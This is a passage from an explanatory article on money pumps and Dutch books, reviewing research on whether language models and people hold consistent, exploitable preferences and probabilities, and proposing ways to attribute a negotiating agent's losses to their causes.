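| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 1 |
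| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 1 |

Qwen had the largest misfit on hotels but failed the fewest tests. Its answers probably varied more between calls, so chance could more easily explain a large misfit. The hotel questions were also structured differently from the others, so the table doesn't show that models are worse at judging hotels.

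Ford and colleagues also compared direct answers with answers in steps, which is closer to a money pump. Suppose a model answers that the traveler would pay $20 to move from X to Y and $20 to move from Y to Z, but that Z is only $25 better than X. A counterpart could charge $20 for each of those moves, then pay the traveler $25 to move back from Z to X, and keep $15. The share of such comparisons with a statistically clear gap ranged from 6% for Qwen to 69% for Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the gaps were smaller than those between the two kinds of question. The experiment involved no trades, so the $15 arbitrage profit is hypothetical.

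It's also unclear whose preferences are inconsistent. The models were estimating what somebody else would pay, and Ford and colleagues didn't ask any real person the same questions. People's answers might have been inconsistent too. The test also assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to the traveler, which rules out a fixed budget. Someone who can't spend more than $300 might give that as the most they would pay for either of two rooms and still strongly prefer one of them.

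### Are a model's defaults preferences?

Buchanan and Foster tested whether the choices that models make by default are stable enough to count as preferences. Before a language model produces a fragment of text, it calculates a score for every possible fragment. A setting called temperature determines how often it picks something other than the highest score. If *u*(A) and *u*(B) are the scores for answering "A" and "B", and *τ* is the temperature, then

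log[*P*(A)/*P*(B)] = [*u*(A) − *u*(B)]/*τ*.

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the model picks A 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.5. Buchanan and Foster prove that this is the same as adding a random shock to each score and choosing the option with the highest total, which is a standard economic model of human choice. The model's answers can therefore vary even if its underlying values are fixed.

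For seven models with published weights, Buchanan and Foster read the scores directly, so random sampling couldn't affect the results. They averaged over both orders of each menu to remove the effect of position. Between 95.7% and 100% of the triples that could be tested were transitive. The few exceptions are real inconsistencies in the scores, though the options involved may have been nearly tied.

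For most of the private models, Buchanan and Foster had to estimate the probabilities from repeated answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest transitivity score in the study, 0.857. Sampling may explain part of that, because an option that a model picks 55% of the time will get fewer than half of 25 answers about 31% of the time. But the two OpenAI models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were sampled in the same way and had perfect scores of 1.000.

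The models did worse when an irrelevant detail changed. Given two identical portfolios labelled A and B, most of them put nearly all the probability on one label. Buchanan and Foster point out that this loses no money, since the portfolios are the same. The preference for one label could matter when the options are nearly the same and a counterpart chooses which to list first.

Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two also changed the odds between those two. Gemma 4 had the lowest score for resisting this change, 0.122, and Llama 3.1 8B had the highest, 0.920. On a single menu, a score of 0.122 means that the odds changed by a factor of about 15. A change that large could raise an undecided model's chance of picking one portfolio from 50% to 94%, but it would lower a 99.9% chance only to about 98.5%. Buchanan and Foster find that the order of a model's preferences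 is fairly stable but their strength isn't, and that changes in strength affect the model's choices mainly when it is close to indifferent.

The paper concludes that the defaults count as preferences, within limits. The models answered without reasoning first, so agents that reason through a negotiation might choose differently.

A stable default can still be the wrong one for the principal. Buchanan and Foster estimated how strongly each model avoided risk, using the formula

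value = *μ* − *β*(*σ*² + *μ*²),

where *μ* is the expected return in percent, *σ* its standard deviation, and a higher *β* means more aversion to risk. Every model avoided risk, but *β* ranged from about 0.003 for the Qwen 3 models to 0.011 for Ministral 3. Take a portfolio with a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 15%, and another with 10% and 30%. By the formula, Qwen prefers the riskier portfolio and Ministral the safer one.

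Suppose a firm holds the safer portfolio and its prompt doesn't mention risk. If it uses Qwen one month and Ministral the next, its agent pays a fee to switch to the riskier portfolio and then another to switch back. The firm ends up with its original portfolio and has lost two fees, although both models chose consistently. Buchanan and Foster show that a principal can replace the default by training the model further. They set a target *β* of 0.0045 for Llama 3.1 8B, and the model's choices on menus it hadn't seen in training implied a *β* of 0.00456.

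## Inconsistency that could be exploited and inconsistency that was

The $15 arbitrage profit available from a model's conflicting hotel prices was hypothetical, because nobody offered the model the trades. Most findings that agents are exploitable rest on hypothetical profits like this one. Such figures are useful measures of how badly an agent's purchases or answers conflict. But a real agent might refuse the trades, recognize the loop or change its answers after the first loss. The only way to find out is to offer the trades and collect the money, as economists have done with people.

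### Small sums in the grocery receipts

*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) estimates how much a trader could have made from 494 households that bought groceries at four stores in a Midwestern American city. Checkout scanners recorded their purchases from June 1991 to June 1993. The researchers looked only at food and combined each household's purchases into four-week periods, so that stocking up during a sale would be less likely to look like a change of mind. Each household therefore had 26 baskets, bought at 26 sets of prices.

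Their money pump index for a violation of GARP, the standard consistency test for purchases, is the trader's profit divided by what the household spent in the periods involved. In the earlier example with two goods and two rounds, the trader made $2 from a consumer who spent $10, so the index is 20%.

Four in five households (396 of 494) violated GARP at least once, but mostly by small amounts. The average index was about 6%, or $12.80 for a household with the average monthly food budget of $213. Few households had a typical violation above 10%.

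The index averages over violations and ignores the periods in which a household's purchases didn't conflict, so a household with one violation can score as high as a household with fifty. The 6% figure therefore doesn't mean that a trader could have taken 6% of all the money these households spent on food. Twenty-six baskets can form about 4 × 10²⁵ cycles, too many to check, so the researchers checked only cycles of two, three or four baskets. Checking cycles of three and four baskets added one household to the 395 that had a violation between two baskets.

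Some of the violations may come from errors in the data. Echenique and colleagues used shelf prices, but shoppers with coupons paid less, so a basket that looks like a mistake at shelf prices may have been the best one at the prices the household actually faced. They calculated how large an index such errors could produce in a perfectly consistent household. When they assumed errors as variable as the coupon discounts, errors could explain every violation at the usual 5% significance level. They knew that this test was lenient, so they also tried smaller errors. They had to cut the errors to a fifth before about 5% of the violations were too large to explain at that level.

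The researchers also simulated shoppers who divided the same budgets among the goods at random. On average, only three or four of the 494 simulated shoppers violated GARP, far fewer than among the real households. An agent could therefore pass a GARP test on data like these without having stable preferences.

Nobody tried to extract money from the households' inconsistent purchases. Echenique and colleagues call their arbitrager "a fictional character" and take no position on whether real traders drive inconsistent consumers out of the market. A real arbitrager would have had to know in advance what a household would buy and act as an intermediary between it and the supermarket.

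According to *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on a language model in 2023. They had GPT-3.5 divide budgets between two goods and scored its choices on an efficiency index, which measures how much slack must be allowed in each budget for the choices to count as consistent. GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997, which means less than 0.3% slack, and did better than people in comparable experiments.

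A trader could still make a large profit from purchases with a high efficiency score, though. Echenique and colleagues construct three purchases that have a perfect efficiency score but a money pump index that can be arbitrarily close to 100%. The efficiency index depends only on the comparison in a cycle that is easiest to break, whereas the money pump index adds up the trader's gains from every comparison in the cycle.

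### Betting against a model's forecasts

The same accounting works for beliefs. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models how likely a stock's return was to fall in a given range, and treated each answer as the price of a bet. If a model's answer is 40%, a trader may buy a bet from it or sell one to it for $40, and the bet pays $100 if the event happens. A Dutch book is a set of such bets that earns the trader a profit whatever happens. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a trader can construct one exactly when no probability distribution fits all the stated probabilities.

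In their worked example, the ranges are measured in standard deviations of the stock's recent daily returns. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to only 0.7833. If each bet pays $100, a trader can buy the two narrow bets for $78.33 and sell the wide one for $81.67, which puts the trader $3.34 ahead before the market opens.

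| Return | Trader receives on the narrow bets | Trader pays on the wide bet | Trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 0 | $100 | $100 | $3.34 |
| Between 0 and 1 | $100 | $100 | $3.34 |
| Anywhere else | $0 | $0 | $3.34 |

The trader can multiply the profit by making larger bets, so *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which also searches models' probabilities for Dutch books, records only whether one exists. Andrews and Sarkar instead fix the total stake, counting each bet as the amount it would pay, and find the set of bets with the highest guaranteed profit. Here that profit is $3.34 on $300, or about 1.1 cents per dollar.

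This figure is also the smallest correction that would make the probabilities consistent, with the two lower probabilities raised by 1.1 percentage points each and the highest lowered by the same amount. A model could therefore protect itself with a dealer's margin. If it sold each $100 bet for $1.11 more than its stated probability implies and bought for $1.11 less, the trader would make no profit.

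Andrews and Sarkar ran the test on 100 stock-date pairs from late 2025. Each model saw the stock's previous 60 daily returns, without the company's name, and answered 14 questions about the next day's return. The questions covered every combination of one, two or three out of four ranges. Each question went to a separate session, as if different users had asked.

OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B had the most consistent probabilities of the 15 models. They could be exploited for a guaranteed profit of 0.2 cents per dollar on average, and at least 1 cent in six of the 100 cases. Rounding could explain at most 0.005 cents. Mistral Small 3.2 had the least consistent probabilities, with a guaranteed profit of 19.9 cents per dollar. On average, making its 14 answers consistent would have required changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points. The models differed much less in accuracy,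 although the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate.

Chance explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's result, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions. Asking the questions in separate sessions seems to matter more. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in a single prompt, the profit fell almost to zero, so the model could evidently make its answers consistent when it was given the questions together.

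### A remark about coffee

The researchers then added a short irrelevant note from the person requesting the forecast. In one note the person mentioned having had coffee that morning, in another that their phone battery was at 70%, and in a third that they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. Most of the seven notes made GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities less consistent. The gut feeling and an expression of optimism had the largest effects, and the notes could raise the guaranteed profit tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar tried the notes only on this model, so the other 14 may react differently.

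A number like 70% could make a model's answers inconsistent by pulling them all upwards. The model might then give 70% to an event and 70% to its opposite. A trader could sell it a $100 bet on each for $70, pay out $100 on whichever one won, and keep $40. Useful information also reduced consistency in some cases. Telling the model the company's name reduced it slightly, and adding a news headline reduced it much more.

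A counterpart could add a remark like these to a negotiation without giving anything up. This would exploit the model's reaction to words as well as its inconsistency. The experiment did not test this. It tested probabilities, and a model whose probabilities are perfectly consistent could still have cyclic preferences. It also involved no bets. Andrews and Sarkar point out that the forecasts weren't tradable and treat the profits as a measure of inconsistency rather than as financial returns. A model might hesitate to stake $40 on a forecast of 40% that it gave when nothing depended on it.

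### Consistent answers that are worth nothing

If inconsistency costs money, an obvious remedy is to train models to be consistent. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) penalized a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, whenever a simulated trader could have made a guaranteed profit from its answers. The trader could bet on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in two question formats (Russian yes-or-no and English true-or-false).

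The penalty reduced the typical profit from a claim and its negation to 0.3 cents per dollar, compared with 33 cents after ordinary training on factual questions. But two of the four training runs achieved this by sacrificing accuracy. Dragonevskiy found that a model could collapse either by giving every claim a probability of 50%, which is consistent but useless, or by giving extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but had little to do with the facts.

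Adding a second penalty, for inaccurate probabilities, largely solved the problem. Eight of ten new runs met the standard for stability, and the typical profit stayed below 0.2 cents. The models answered 85% of factual questions correctly, slightly more than models trained without either penalty.

The guaranteed profit had been misleading even before any training, because it can't distinguish well-founded consistency from extreme certainty. A larger version of the model, with 7 billion parameters, was almost completely certain of nearly all its answers. Its typical profit within a single format was close to zero, which at first seemed to suggest that larger models are more consistent, until Dragonevskiy discovered this certainty. An agent that gives 99% to a false claim and 1% to its negation is safe from Dutch books, but it will pay $99 for a bet that returns nothing. Dragonevskiy worked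 alone on models of at most 7 billion parameters, and the results have had no external peer review.

### Must a next-word predictor be exploitable?

Dragonevskiy also argues that ordinary training creates inconsistency by itself. Suppose half the writers in a collection of texts assert a claim and half deny it, and those who assert it tend to write more formally. A model that predicts these texts perfectly might give "yes" a probability of 70% when asked formally and 30% when asked informally. A trader could buy a $100 bet on the claim for $30 by asking informally, sell it for $70 by asking formally, and keep $40 whether or not the claim is true. Both answers correctly predict what the writers would say, so training on more text wouldn't remove the difference.

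Goldstein's *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* goes further and argues that every next-word predictor must be open to both Dutch books and money pumps. His reason is that picking the action that best serves an agent's aims, given its beliefs, is a different task from picking the description of an action that is most likely to follow a prompt. In one of his examples, a model gives "yes" a probability of 40% when asked whether A is true, 40% for B, and 80% for "A or B". These probabilities are consistent if A and B can't both be true, but a model that always gives the likelier answer will deny A, deny B and affirm "A or B".

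Choices can go wrong in a similar way, as in the paradox of majority voting. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to each of three rankings being right.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking 1 | A | B | C |
| Ranking 2 | B | C | A |
| Ranking 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three rankings put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. If the model always gives the most likely answer, its choices will form a cycle every time, even though each ranking is transitive. Some evidence suggests that real models resemble this one. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that every model tested had inconsistencies that a single ranking plus random noise can't explain.

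Goldstein's conclusion depends on assuming that the probabilities a model gives to words depend on what the words mean, and that an ideally rational model would be uncertain about which option is preferable. A model that was sure of ranking 1 would never produce the cycle. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, three of the models ranked investments without any cycles. Goldstein may well be right that nothing in next-word prediction guarantees consistent choices, but that doesn't mean every model will be inconsistent about goods that someone could sell to it.

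Goldstein also grants that his results may not apply to a model that gets all the questions in one conversation, where it can take its earlier answers into account. An agent that starts each deal in a new conversation would be more vulnerable to money pumps, because it keeps its goods between deals but not its memory. Goldstein sees a possible benefit in this vulnerability, since people might use money pumps to drain a dangerous AI's resources.

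### A student loses 149 points

Research on money pumps in people grew out of a finding that the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reported in 1968: people's choices between bets often contradict the prices they put on them. Many people choose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second bet. Economists call this preference reversal. The opposite pattern is much rarer.

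In an interview published by Lichtenstein and Slovic, Lichtenstein questioned a male college student about two bets. He had just chosen between them three times and priced each one three times.

| | Bet A (long shot) | Bet B (safe bet) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 11 in 36 | 35 in 36 |
| Prize | 1,600 points | 400 points |
| Loss otherwise | 150 points | 100 points |
| Average result | 385 points | 386 points |
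| The student's prices | 500, 650 and 550 | 400, 400 and 400 |
| Times chosen | 0 | 3 |

The two bets are worth almost the same on average. The student saw the conflict when Lichtenstein pointed it out, but it didn't bother him, and he doubted she could persuade him that his answers were irrational. She then proposed what she called a money pump game. He agreed to buy Bet A for his own price of 550 points, swapped it for Bet B because he preferred B, and sold B back for 401 points. These trades left him with neither bet, as before, and 149 points poorer.

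As soon as he had made the swap, he remarked that he was losing money, but he still agreed to the last trade. Afterwards he laughed and asked how many times they were going to do this. Lichtenstein told him she could continue indefinitely if he stuck to his answers.

Even then, the student found it hard to say what he would change. He thought he might reconsider the 550 points, but to escape the pump he would have had to go down to 399, and he felt A was worth more than that. He could also have started choosing A, but he said he wouldn't be happier playing it. He still preferred B when the interview ended.

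He explained the price of 550 by saying that he had roughly a one-in-three chance of winning. A third of 1,600 is 533, so he seems to have left out the much larger chance of losing 150. If so, the pump exploited a pricing mistake at least as much as a cycle in his preferences.

The trades took place only in conversation, with points, after the experiment was over. The student agreed to each step as Lichtenstein explained it, and she said she was pushing him "very hard". He might therefore not have made the same cycle of trades with a stranger and his own money.

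### Losses that the rules imposed

In later experiments, participants actually incurred the losses. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien published an early experiment of this kind in 1985, and Chu and Chu (1990) tested whether people learn from being pumped in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) describe the procedure in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept in Repeated Markets*. Participants chose between bets and priced them. Whenever their choices and prices conflicted, they had to make the losing cycle of trades that their answers implied.

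In such a cycle, the participant buys the long shot at their own price, swaps it for the safe bet, sells that at their own lower price and loses the difference. Someone who priced the long shot at $5.50 and the safe bet at $4.00 would lose $1.50 each time. Participants who met the same pair of bets again quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and they also did so when Chu and Chu gave them new pairs.

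Chu and Chu's participants actually lost money, but they had no chance to stop halfway when they noticed that they were losing. In the standard example of three swaps, the agent accepts each offer as it comes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people's stated prices and choices were exploitable and that a loss made them change their answers. It is weaker evidence that a counterpart with no power to enforce the trades could have made the same money.

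*Rationality Spillovers* (Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2003) tested whether people apply the lesson of a money pump to other decisions. After a money pump, participants also gave more consistent answers to hypothetical questions, in which nobody could take their money and the prizes were experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. Mainly, they put lower prices on the gambles they were unlikely to win.

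In a 2007 follow-up, Cherry and Shogren explained money pumps with hypothetical examples instead of taking participants' money, and found similar effects. So losing money may not be necessary if people understand how the pump works. They also found that money-pumping participants lowered the prices they later put on unlikely prizes outside the preference reversal tasks. The participants may therefore not have learned to check their prices against their choices, since putting lower prices on all unlikely prizes would also produce fewer reversals.

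Payment can also make people more consistent without a money pump. In two experiments from the 1970s, paying people according to their answers made little difference to the overall rate of reversals. But Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2010), in *Preference Reversals*, reanalyzed the existing data and found that choices and prices agreed better when the payment scheme rewarded truthful answers. Under those schemes, a model of people with stable preferences who make occasional errors fitted the data as well as any model could. Some of the inconsistency that a pump would exploit may therefore be error that disappears when people are paid for truthful answers.

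### Why the lesson may not travel

Loomes and colleagues warn against concluding from these experiments that markets cure inconsistency by making people who choose inconsistently lose money and learn. It isn't surprising that people react to an obvious loss a few minutes after the answer that caused it, but ordinary buying and selling rarely gives such quick and clear feedback. Outside the laboratory, they argue, transparent money pumps are found mostly in confidence tricks. People probably protect themselves from those with simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers on the doorstep or by e-mail, rather than by making their preferences consistent. Professional arbitrage helps set market prices, but it affects ordinary consumers only indirectly.

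People in a normal market can also make many mistakes without losing money. Someone who bids too much for a bet loses money only if they win the auction at a price above what the bet is worth to them. If another bidder wins, or the price turns out low, the overbidder has no reason to bid less.

Loomes and colleagues therefore ran repeated markets in which nobody exploited individual participants. They studied preference reversal and another well-known inconsistency, people's tendency to demand far more to sell something than they would pay to buy it. The gap between the two prices shrank as people gained experience, but preference reversal did not.

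An earlier auction experiment found that reversals declined with repetition. Loomes and colleagues suspect that its auction format caused at least some of the decline. In a second-price selling auction, the person who asks the least sells the bet and receives the second-lowest asking price. The market price is therefore lower than most people's asking prices. People who are unsure of a bet's value tend to adjust their asking prices toward the prices they have seen, so they ask for less over time. Asking prices can fall further for long shots than for safe bets, because the range of reasonable prices for a safe bet is narrow. Reversals then become rarer even if nobody has become more consistent.

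The same caution applies to language models. In Dragonevskiy's training runs, the penalty led all four models to leave the trader almost no profit on a claim and its negation, but two of them did so by giving useless answers.

### No pump yet for a language model

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have carried out a money pump against a language-model agent, with a counterpart offering the swaps and keeping the proceeds. Several experiments resemble one in wording or design.

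The most likely exception is a 2025 chapter by Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper on Dutch books and money pumps in language models. Andrews cites it for the observation that inconsistent probabilities and cyclic preferences make models "directly exploitable" by anyone who constructs the right bets or trades. That description fits equally well whether a counterpart made the trades in the experiment or the researchers derived them from the models' answers.

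The same ambiguity affects earlier work on beliefs. In *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, Asher and Bhar (2024) predicted that language models would be open to Dutch books because a model may give different probabilities to sentences that mean the same thing. They report that ChatGPT failed to recognize such equivalences "and so was subject to Dutch books". They inferred this from ChatGPT's answers rather than from bets it lost.

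In the test that *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) describes, experimenters ask a model which of two resources it would rather have, repeat the question for every pair, and search the answers for cycles. They then show the model one of its cycles and ask whether it wants to change its preferences to remove it. They do not try to exploit the cycle by offering swaps for a fee, as a trader running a money pump would.

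## How to divide one agent's losses among their causes

If a language-model agent starts a money-pump experiment with $50 and finishes with $42, it has lost $8. The final balance doesn't show whether the agent haggled badly, believed a false claim, misread its instructions or had cyclic preferences. To find out, the experimenter has to value each trade separately and then rerun the ones that produced a loss.

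### A loop that costs $8

Suppose the experimenter assigns an agent values of $30 for item A, $25 for B and $20 for C, and gives it C and $50. The agent pays $3 to swap C for B and $4 to swap B for A. The counterpart then sends a message praising C, and the agent pays $1 to swap A for C.

| Swap | Change in value of goods | Price | Agent's gain | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C for B | +$5 | $3 | +$2 | $47 |
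| B for A | +$5 | $4 | +$1 | $43 |
| A for C | −$10 | $1 | −$11 | $42 |
| Whole loop | $0 | $8 | −$8 | $42 |

The agent is back to holding C but has $8 less, so by the closed-loop test no fixed values could justify all three swaps. Under the assigned values, the first two swaps, which took the agent from C to A, were sound and raised the total worth of its goods and money from $70 to $73. The mistake was the third swap, a below-reservation trade in which the agent gave up A and cut the total to $62.

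To measure bargaining losses, the experimenter also needs to know the lowest prices the counterpart would have accepted. Suppose the counterpart would have accepted $1 for B and $1 for A. The agent would have paid up to $5 for each, so each swap had a surplus of $4, which a price of $3 would have split evenly. Compared with that even split, the agent lost nothing on B, for which it paid $3, and lost $1 on A, for which it paid $4. Compared with the best achievable price of $1, it lost $2 on B and $3 on A.

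### Counting each dollar once

The ledger now contains a loss of $8 over the whole loop, a loss of $11 on the swap of A for C, and a bargaining loss of $1. Adding these up to $20 would be wrong, because the $8 is the $11 loss minus the $3 that the agent gained on its way to A. A paper that reported "$8 lost to a money pump and $11 lost below reservation" would count the same dollars twice.

The separate losses add up to the total if the experimenter measures them all against one baseline. An agent that paid $3 for B and $3 for A, and then refused to trade, would finish with A and $44, together worth $74. The agent in the ledger finished with $62, which is $12 less. Overpaying for A accounts for $1 of that difference, and giving A up accounts for the other $11.

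The same caution applies to purchase data. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) proves that the total money pump equals both the least value a consumer must have wasted and the least it must have overspent, so all three measure the same loss. In the ledger, that minimum is $8, because the three gains add up to −$8 under any fixed values. The assigned values put the waste higher, at $11, because they also imply that the agent gained $3 on the other swaps.

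Better bargaining could not have made the last trade worthwhile for both sides. If the counterpart's limits reflect fixed values of its own, A is worth $2 more to it than C, so it would pay at most $2 to get A for C, while the agent should demand at least $10. At the prices in the ledger, the counterpart gains $2, $3 and $3, which add up to the $8 that the agent loses. The first two swaps created $4 of value each, and the last one destroyed that $8.

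### Where the $30 comes from

All these calculations depend on the assigned values. An experimenter can't expect people to care about a token just because they are told it is worth $30. In *Experimental economics*, the economist Vernon Smith (1976) argued that laboratory studies of suitably motivated people can help test theories of the wider economy. His solution, now called induced-value theory, is to motivate people with a right to claim money. As Smith explains in a later chapter, the experimenter promises a buyer a stated payment for the units they acquire. Without that right, the buyer would have no more reason to buy than an investor would have to buy Chrysler shares with no claim on the company's earnings.

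If participants can cash in a token for $30, the experimenter can value it at $30 without knowing their tastes. The experimenter still has to assume that they prefer more money to less, and that the payment outweighs boredom, the pleasure of winning and any feelings about the other traders.

A language model normally has no claim to any payment, and experimenters use an instruction in its prompt in place of money. A model that swaps a $30 token for a $20 one has failed to follow that instruction, and its principal would bear the $10 loss, whereas a person who made the same swap would lose their own money.

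Assigned values can also reveal losses that never appear in anyone's balance. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) reran a market that Smith had tested on people in 1962. Each of the 11 buyers and 11 sellers had a private price limit between $0.75 and $3.25 in its prompt. The ideal outcome was six trades a round at about $2.00, for a total surplus of $7.50. In their worst round, averaged over ten runs, markets of GPT-5.4 agents reached only 36% of that surplus, so the traders together missed about $4.80. Many of these agents kept improving their offers by a cent instead of closing a deal. Their balances show no loss, because an agent that doesn't trade keeps what it has.

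Struski and colleagues also let the agents trade at a loss. Automatically blocking such trades would protect the principals, but it would hide the mistake that matters most in the ledger, which is agreeing to a losing trade.

### Why did the agent give up A?

The ledger shows where the agent made its mistake, but not why. The design below combines existing methods for isolating most of the possible causes, though no published experiment appears to have used them all on one agent. Each test returns the agent to the moment when it holds A and $43, changes one thing, and again offers it C in exchange for A and $1.

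| Change | If the agent still gives up A | If it now keeps A |
|---|---|---|
| None, but many repetitions | It has a stable tendency to accept | The original trade was probably a random error |
| No praise for C | It didn't need persuading | The praise led to the trade |
| Same values in different words | The wording is probably not the cause | It misread or misapplied the original prompt |
| A fixed offer with no discussion | Haggling is not the cause | Something in the exchange led it to accept |
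| A program that applies the assigned values | The rules or records of the experiment are faulty | The agent failed to act on its values |

The experimenter should repeat the offer first, because the other comparisons mean little without repetition. If the agent gives up A in 2 of 50 repetitions, the average cost is 44 cents an offer, and the experimenter should look for the source of an occasional slip. If it gives up A in 45, the experimenter should look for a systematic cause. An agent that never gives up A in 50 offers could still have an error rate of up to about 6%.

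A large sample of different negotiations can't replace repeated runs of the same one. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, which introduced TERMS-Bench, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put each model through 1,800 negotiations but ran each negotiation only once. That gives a precise average, but it can't show whether one surprising deal would happen again.

Their counterpart is still a good template for the test without praise. A program decides the price and whether to accept before a language model puts the decision into words, so the wording can't affect the offer. The messages hinted at the counterpart's attitude in some versions, and the program muted those hints in others. Although the hints were useful information, they seem to have made the agents bargain slightly worse. All 13 models got a smaller share of the surplus with the hints, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage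 points, and for nine of them the difference was too large to put down to chance.

Assigned values make persuasion easier to identify than in an ordinary market. The prompt has already fixed what C is worth, so praise for C gives the agent no relevant information, whereas a buyer may learn something about a used printer from praise for it. If the agent accepts more often after the praise than after a neutral message of the same length, it has made a mistake rather than responded to evidence.

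Rewording the prompt requires more care. One version might say that the principal values A at $30, and another that the agent can redeem A for $30. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the results of consistency tests on language models vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject matter. It recommends treating the results as diagnostics of a trained system rather than as evidence of a stable utility function. Andrews suggests fixing one role or persona and testing consistency within it. An agent that prefers A when told to act as a collector and C when told to act as a reseller may be consistent in both roles. The experimenter should therefore run all three swaps under each wording and not combine choices made under different wordings.

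The experimenter can also measure an agent's effective reservation value by varying the price in fixed offers. An agent that follows its values will give up A for C only if it also receives at least $10. If an agent instead accepts C and $4 but refuses C and $2, it is acting as though A were worth between $2 and $4 more than C. If it accepts at any price, it probably isn't comparing values.

The program in the last row calculates its gain from each swap and accepts if the result is zero or more. Offered all three swaps from the start, it would pay $3 for B and $4 for A, then refuse to give up A. It would also lose $1 in bargaining, as the agent did, but would avoid the $11 mistake. Even a simple program can outperform a language model. Zhang and colleagues tested one that moved 30% of the way to its limit with every offer. It got 39% of the surplus, compared with 19% for GPT-4o-mini and 69%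 for Claude Opus 4.6, the best model.

### Choices before and after the trade

None of those tests shows whether the agent had cyclic preferences. To find out, the experimenter has to offer the agent free choices between A and B, B and C, and A and C, both before the praise and after the trades. The choice between A and C is the most informative.

| Before the praise | After the trades | Likely explanation |
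|---|---|---|
| A | A | It preferred A throughout and made an error in that trade |
| A | C | The praise, or the trading itself, changed its preference |
| C | C | It already preferred C to A |
| C | A | It may have learned from the loss |

If an agent chose A over B, B over C and C over A before the praise, its preferences were already cyclic. If it chose C over both A and B, it ranked C highest. It would have ignored the assigned values, but its preferences wouldn't be cyclic, and its swap of C for B would need another explanation.

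Asking these questions may change the answers. An agent that has just said it prefers A to C can read that statement when offered the swap, and may refuse to stay consistent with it. GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities became almost perfectly consistent when Andrews and Sarkar put all their questions in one prompt, which is some evidence that questions interact in this way. The questions might also alert the agent to the loop before trading starts.

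An experimenter can copy a language model's conversation at any point, question the copy, and let the original continue trading unquestioned. With people, the experimenter can only question some participants and leave others alone. The copy has the same history as the original, but the original might have answered differently because responses are sampled. Comparing many questioned and unquestioned runs would show how much the questions themselves affect the agent's behavior.

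### When two causes share one loss

The tests may identify more than one cause, and the causes' effects don't necessarily add up. The invented figures below show how often an agent gives up A in 100 offers, and its average loss per offer, under each combination of prompt and message.

| Prompt | With praise for C | Without praise |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 80 times, $8.80 | 8 times, $0.88 |
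| New wording | 20 times, $2.20 | 6 times, $0.66 |

Removing the praise alone saves $7.92 per offer, rewording the prompt alone saves $6.60, and making both changes saves $8.14. The savings overlap because the praise increases the loss mostly under the original wording, so either change prevents much of the same loss. Adding the two separate savings would give $14.52, which is more than the agent was losing.

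An experimenter who tested one change at a time would credit each change with most of the $8.80. The remedy is to test the changes in combination and report what each one saves and under which conditions. Zhang and colleagues supply the missing information in a fixed order, which lets them divide a shortfall into parts that add up to 100%, but some of those parts are negative.

### Would the test catch an agent that chose at random?

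An agent that passes a consistency test may have consistent preferences, or the test may be too easy. Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, proposed a way to check how easy the test is, which Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013) explain and extend in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*. The experimenter simulates participants who spend their budgets at random. The share of them who violate GARP is the test's power against random choice. If random choosers nearly always pass, passing is very weak evidence that an agent's preferences are consistent.

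Andreoni and colleagues applied the method to two experiments on people. In one, participants divided money between themselves and someone else. In the other, they traded off the size of a prize against the chance of winning it.

| Experiment | Random choosers who violated GARP | Real participants who did |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing money | 75% | 9% |
| Choosing gambles | 91% | 44% |

In both, real participants were much more consistent than random choosers would have been. But Andreoni and colleagues point out that the random benchmark can overstate a test's power, because it ignores where people actually choose. Two budgets can reveal a conflict only if their budget lines cross. If people rarely choose near the crossing point, even an inconsistent person will probably pass the test.

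An alternative to random spending is to mix real participants' choices, taking one person's choice from the first budget and another's from the second. In an example with two participants and two budgets, random spending violates GARP about 12% of the time. Mixing produces violations 25% of the time for one set of choices and never for another, although the budgets are identical. An experimenter could mix choices from repeated runs of a language model in the same way.

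Power also depends on the number of options, but in opposite ways for the two main kinds of test. If an agent chooses between every pair of *n* items by flipping a coin, the chance that its choices form a ranking is *n*!/2^(*n*(*n* − 1)/2), because *n*! of the equally likely patterns are rankings. Its chance of producing a cycle therefore rises quickly as the experimenter adds items.

| Items | Pairs to choose between | Coin-flipping agents that show a cycle |
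|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 25% |
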